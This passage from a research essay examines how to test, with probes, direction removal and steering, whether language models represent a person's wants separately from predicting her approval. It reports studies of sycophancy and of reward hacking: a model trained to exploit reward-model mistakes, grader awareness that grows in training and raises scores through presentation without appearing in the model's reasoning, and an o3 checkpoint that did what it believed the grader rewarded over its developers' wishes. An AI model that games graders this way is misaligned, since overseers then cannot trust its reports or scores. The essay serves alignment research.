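Suppose h and w each had only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · w is 2, and h′ = h − 2w = (0.8, −0.6). The product h′ · w is 0, so the old probe can no longer tell the wants apart. The same information may lie along other directions, so the tester trains a new probe on the changed activations, removes its direction, and repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing.

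If disrupting the model's estimate of what a person wants lowers the accuracy of its approval forecast from 84 to 83 percent, the forecast has lost only 1 of the 34 points by which it beat guessing. The estimate is present but hardly used. If accuracy falls to 61 percent, the forecast has lost 23 of those points and seems to depend on the estimate.

Another possible explanation for the 83 percent result is that the removal missed a copy of the want in a form the probes can't detect. The shop owner and the instructor also help test this, because nobody can predict their clicks on the faked program better than chance without some information about what they want. If the model still gets these cases right after the removal, that information must have survived somewhere. If its predictions for them were no better than chance even before the removal, the forecast doesn't use the want.

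### Telling use from damage

A fall to 61 percent could also mean that the tester has damaged the model. Directions in a network overlap, so removing one piece of information can distort others, such as what the judge knows or whether the program crashed. The tester can check for this by making other changes of the same size. The table continues the invented example with three models that all start at 84 percent.

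| What the tester removes | Want hardly used | Forecast runs through the want | Removal does damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| What the judge wants | 83% | 61% | 61% |
| Random directions, scaled to the same size of change | 84% | 83% | 63% |
| Which programming language she uses | 84% | 82% | 62% |

Almost any change of that size ruins the third model's forecast, so its fall to 61 percent provides no evidence about wants. The tester should also confirm that a probe for what the judge knows works as well as before, and that the model still correctly forecasts a thumbs down for programs that crash, which hardly anybody wants.

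Replacing the want is more informative than removing it. In a case with the shop owner, the tester changes the activations to resemble those for the instructor. If the forecast depends on wants and beliefs, the predicted chance of a thumbs up should fall when the judge has seen only green marks and rise when she has heard about the fake. Damage from the change would more likely push both forecasts toward 50 percent, and changing a direction that only represented "pleased" would raise both.

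*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar test on simulated agents. The researchers edit an agent's belief or desire inside the trained model, give the simulated agent the same belief or desire, and compare the goal the model predicts with the goal the agent chooses. They then check whether the two match more often than they would if the goals were shuffled. They run this test because accurate predictions of beliefs and desires don't by themselves show that a model uses them as separate causes.

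Side effects are a problem in practice. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), researchers found a direction meant to reduce a model's agreement with false claims and steered against it by shifting the activations along that direction while the model wrote. This also reduced the model's agreement with true claims about hard facts, by 30 percent when the prompt was neutral and by 3 percent when it was casual. Testing only the casual prompt would have greatly understated this side effect.

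### Evidence about wants

The closest existing study is *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), by an independent researcher. Kwon used a probe to test whether a language model represents what people want, recognition or criticism, when they show it something they have made. The two messages in each pair ended with the same sentences, for example presenting a birdhouse and saying that it works now, and only the sentence before them indicated what the sender wanted. Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each want, and always tested the probe on phrasings that weren't in its training data.

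In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 74 percent at layer 6 to 100 percent at layer 24. A classifier given only the words got 48 percent, and probes trained on shuffled labels got at most 61 percent at the layers Kwon reports. All six models in the main comparison reached 100 percent. The probe got 99 percent in two models with only pretraining, so these models had learned to represent what the person wanted without any training on ratings.

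The probe also worked, with 87 to 95 percent accuracy, when the sender only implied what she wanted, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or that it was going into her portfolio. Presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, and the words alone were enough to reach 65 percent accuracy, so Kwon checked whether the probe was detecting warmth instead. A probe trained only on warm messages distinguished the two wants in neutral messages 63 to 83 percent of the time. Warmth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may explain a good part of it in models with accuracy near 63 percent.

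These results support the argument that pretraining leads models to represent what people want. But the models didn't always act on it. Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition, even though the probe could identify their want perfectly. This resembles the gap that SimpleToM found between knowing what a character is aware of and predicting her behavior. Kwon found it in three of the six models, and steering mostly closed it:

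| Model | Replies that respected the wish for recognition | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |

In the two Qwen models, none of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect. But steering toward recognition also took feedback away from people who had asked for it. In the Qwen models, the share who got it fell from 77 and 80 percent to 7 and 12 percent. This could be because the model now represents everyone as wanting recognition, or because Kwon had turned down its tendency to give feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation by noting that the direction for the want is almost at right angles to a direction fitted to the feedback itself. That is fairly weak evidence, because Kwon estimated the feedback direction from few and unbalanced replies, and two directions at right angles can still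 affect the same behavior.

For another pair of wants, having a difficulty heard or having it solved, the probe was 71 to 86 percent accurate. But random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned direction did, which Kwon reports as a null result. So a probe can detect a want in the activations even when experiments don't show that the model uses it.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect. Steering at layer 28 worked for every message. Removing the want only at the layer where the probe works best could therefore give a misleading result.

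Kwon measured how models reply to people, and didn't examine forecasts of their approval. The same messages could be used to study those forecasts. If each sender received either praise or criticism, the sender who wanted recognition would usually approve of the praise and the other sender of the criticism, so approval and disapproval would be equally common for each want. A researcher could then train one probe for the want and another for approval, replace one want with the other, and see whether the forecasts for praise and criticism move in opposite directions.

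### Evidence about beliefs

To predict the shop owner's click on the faked program, a model also has to represent her belief that it works. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which researchers gave Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B stories about characters with false beliefs. Using probes, the researchers could read off what the character believed separately from what was true. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed how well they answered questions about mental states, including kinds of questions that the researchers hadn't used to train the probes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probing and steering in models that process images as well as text.

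According to the survey, later work found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions represent beliefs more reliably. But their representations of a character's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt, while their representations of the facts were fairly stable. A forecast that depends on a judge's beliefs might therefore be less reliable than one that depends on whether the program works.

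*CoSToM* (2026) covers desires and intentions as well as beliefs. Its method inserts the activations that a model produces while reading a dialogue into a second copy of the same model, which then answers questions about the speakers' mental states. This is more flexible than a probe and can pick up information that a simple classifier would miss. But the second copy can also make its own inferences, so a correct answer might mean that the activations contained what a speaker wanted, or only that they contained enough of the dialogue for the copy to work it out.

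### Evidence about praise and agreement

The sentiment neuron showed that a network can have a compact signal for whether a text is positive. A judge's verdict is more specific than that. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examines three behaviors that are also more specific: agreeing with a user who is right, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and flattering the user. The paper uses only questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody had suggested an answer. In one example, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5.

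For each behavior, the researchers computed the model's average activations with and without it, and took the difference as a direction. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for correct and mistaken agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The cosine between the direction for praise and each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout. By steering with these directions, the researchers could make the model flatter users more without making it agree with more false claims, or agree with more false claims without flattering users more.

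A model that repeats a user's answer writes the same thing whether the answer is right or wrong, but its middle-layer activations differ between the two cases. This makes it more plausible that an approval predictor could distinguish "she got what she wanted" from "she will be pleased" even if the two had always led to the same score. But the activation directions that separate the cases represent the model's own behavior, not a prediction of the user's reaction.

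### Representing what a grader rewards

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers deliberately planted a representation of approval in a model. They made up 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They then used documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these mistakes, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The behaviors that exploit these mistakes have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly, so the model was apparently using one general idea of what scores well.

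Four teams who didn't know any of this then investigated the model, and three found the cause. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many "features", each active in a limited range of contexts. Features related to the mistakes of reward models were active while the model was adding chocolate to a recipe. Anthropic switched these features on and off and found that they caused the model to add chocolate.

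The result shows that the procedure can work for approval, since the researchers found the representation, changed it and saw the behavior change. But they had put the representation there themselves, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces one. They also didn't check whether the model separately represented that the user wanted an ordinary omelette.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 provides evidence from ordinary training, based on a related version of the model in coding tasks. The evidence concerns graders, which score a model's work during training. Graders are often programs or other models, so what they reward is close to human approval but not the same. The researchers used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, applied it to 50 random positions in each transcript, and had another model judge whether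 the descriptions mentioned being graded. Because the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, the researchers also compared activations with directions obtained from pairs of sentences. In one such pair, the first sentence says the assistant is writing code and the second adds that the code will be graded.

The model was more often aware of a grader in tasks where the grader was easier to exploit, and this awareness increased during training. Mostly the model only seemed to register that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to be working out how to satisfy the grader, usually without mentioning this in its written reasoning. When the researchers steered against this awareness, the model earned less reward on these tasks. It also less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it was following the user's instructions. The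 content of its solutions mostly stayed the same, so the representation of the grader affected the score chiefly through presentation.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to setting approval against intent. They changed a model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught another copy the opposite. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task.

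| Saved copy of OpenAI's o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies come from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The later copy mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed its developers wanted something else, so it must have distinguished between the two in some way.

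The researchers had to make the two conflict because changing one belief also changed the other. In early experiments, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it only that European law prefers a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership wanted that style too. The same could happen in a test of an approval predictor. If a tester changes the model's prediction of what a judge will click, its estimate of what she wants may also change, because her clicks are evidence of it.

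Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training and measured behavior, so they didn't locate either preference in the activations. No published study seems to have trained two probes in the same model, one for what a person wants and one for whether she will approve, and then altered the representation of the want to see whether the predicted approval changes.

### Which concept becomes readable first

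Probes can also be used to test the order claim on models whose developers have published copies saved during training. A researcher can train both probes on every copy and see which one first reaches, say, 80 percent accuracy on unfamiliar phrasings. No published study seems to have done this for intent and approval, but related work suggests what to expect and what could go wrong.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes on 37 copies of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, saved every thousand steps during early pretraining.

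| What the probe distinguishes | Example | Works from about step |
|---|---|---|
| Moral from neutral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 |
| Positive from negative words | "excellent food" or "terrible food" | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on the whole sentence | lying to protect or to humiliate a brother | 5,000 |
| Grammatical from ungrammatical word order | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 6,000 |

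The first and third rows are both about morality, yet they are 4,000 steps apart. Reblitz-Richardson warns that the starting point mostly reflects how far single words give away the answer. A comparison would therefore favor approval if verdicts were explicit ("thanks, that worked") and wants had to be inferred, and it would favor intent in the reverse case, where wants were explicit ("I want criticism"). The two sets of cases should be about equally hard for a classifier that uses only the words.

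Chance also affects when a probe begins to work. With different random starting points, the probe in the third row began to work anywhere between steps 4,000 and 7,000, so a gap of a thousand steps between intent and approval would mean little. A first analysis in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), which uses the same 37 copies, showed striking jumps at every five-thousandth step, but these disappeared when the researchers fixed the probes' random starting point.

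If both concepts meet the standard almost immediately, the researcher can still compare how robust they are. Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the activations and records how much it takes to bring a probe's accuracy below 60 percent. The comparison should use a single layer, because activations are larger in deeper layers, which makes those layers look more robust than they are.

The answer may also depend on which kind of approval the researcher tests. Words of praise can be read from the model within a few thousand training steps, but forecasting a thumbs up for the faked program requires tracking a false belief. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models on false-belief stories like Sally's and on versions in which the character watches the move.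 Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in the first stage of pretraining. Even then, they did better than chance on false beliefs only if the text used a word like "thinks". Models could generally report the facts of a scene earlier in training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 50 saved copies of each OLMo 2 model. Larger models generally did better on stories with false beliefs but worse on stories with true ones, which would be unexpected if they had simply got better at tracking beliefs.

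These studies measured answers rather than activations, so the models may have represented beliefs before they could use them. Still, models plausibly learn crude approval first, then wants that people state or clearly imply, and finally approval that depends on mistaken beliefs. If so, the claim that models learn intent before approval would hold for the faked tests but not for praise.

### When a search finds nothing

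Wentworth raises a more basic difficulty in *Alignment By Default*. He thinks a trained network probably has a simple signal for human values, but doubts we would recognize it, because "we don't even know the type signature of the thing we're looking for". In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns. A representation of values might assign a number to each outcome, rank pairs of outcomes, or consist of many separate rules that apply in different situations. A probe for a single direction would detect some of these and miss others.

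The objection is less serious for Kwon's two wants, since a researcher can label each message with one or the other. It is more serious for everything the shop owner wants from her program, which includes correct charges for orders she hasn't thought of and probably code that her next programmer can read. A network may not represent all of that in one place, and might work out each part only when an answer makes it relevant.

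A search can also miss a representation that other methods can find. Using sparse autoencoders, Anthropic failed to detect a model's awareness of graders, but two other methods found it. The researchers suspected that the concept was too complex for the features they had, or that they had interpreted the features poorly. Kwon's first steering direction, the difference between average activations, also failed, but a direction computed differently worked at a later layer.

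A negative result is stronger evidence that a representation doesn't exist if the method would usually find one that did. Suppose we apply Wentworth's 70 percent to intent as the starting probability, and the method gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If it would find an existing representation 90 percent of the time, a negative result lowers the probability that one exists from 70 to about 20 percent. If it would find one only 30 percent of the time, the probability falls only to about 63 percent.

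Researchers can estimate the success rate by deliberately training a representation into a model and then searching for it, as Anthropic did with invented reward-model mistakes. The estimate will probably be too high, because a representation added this way is likely to be more distinct than one the model picked up in pretraining.

The model's behavior provides a further check on a negative probe result. Suppose every probe for what the person wants fails, but the model correctly predicts that the instructor will be pleased to hear about the faked tests and that the shop owner won't. The model must then have some information about what they want, which the probes missed. If the model also gets these predictions wrong, the negative result is much more believable, at least for wants of this kind.
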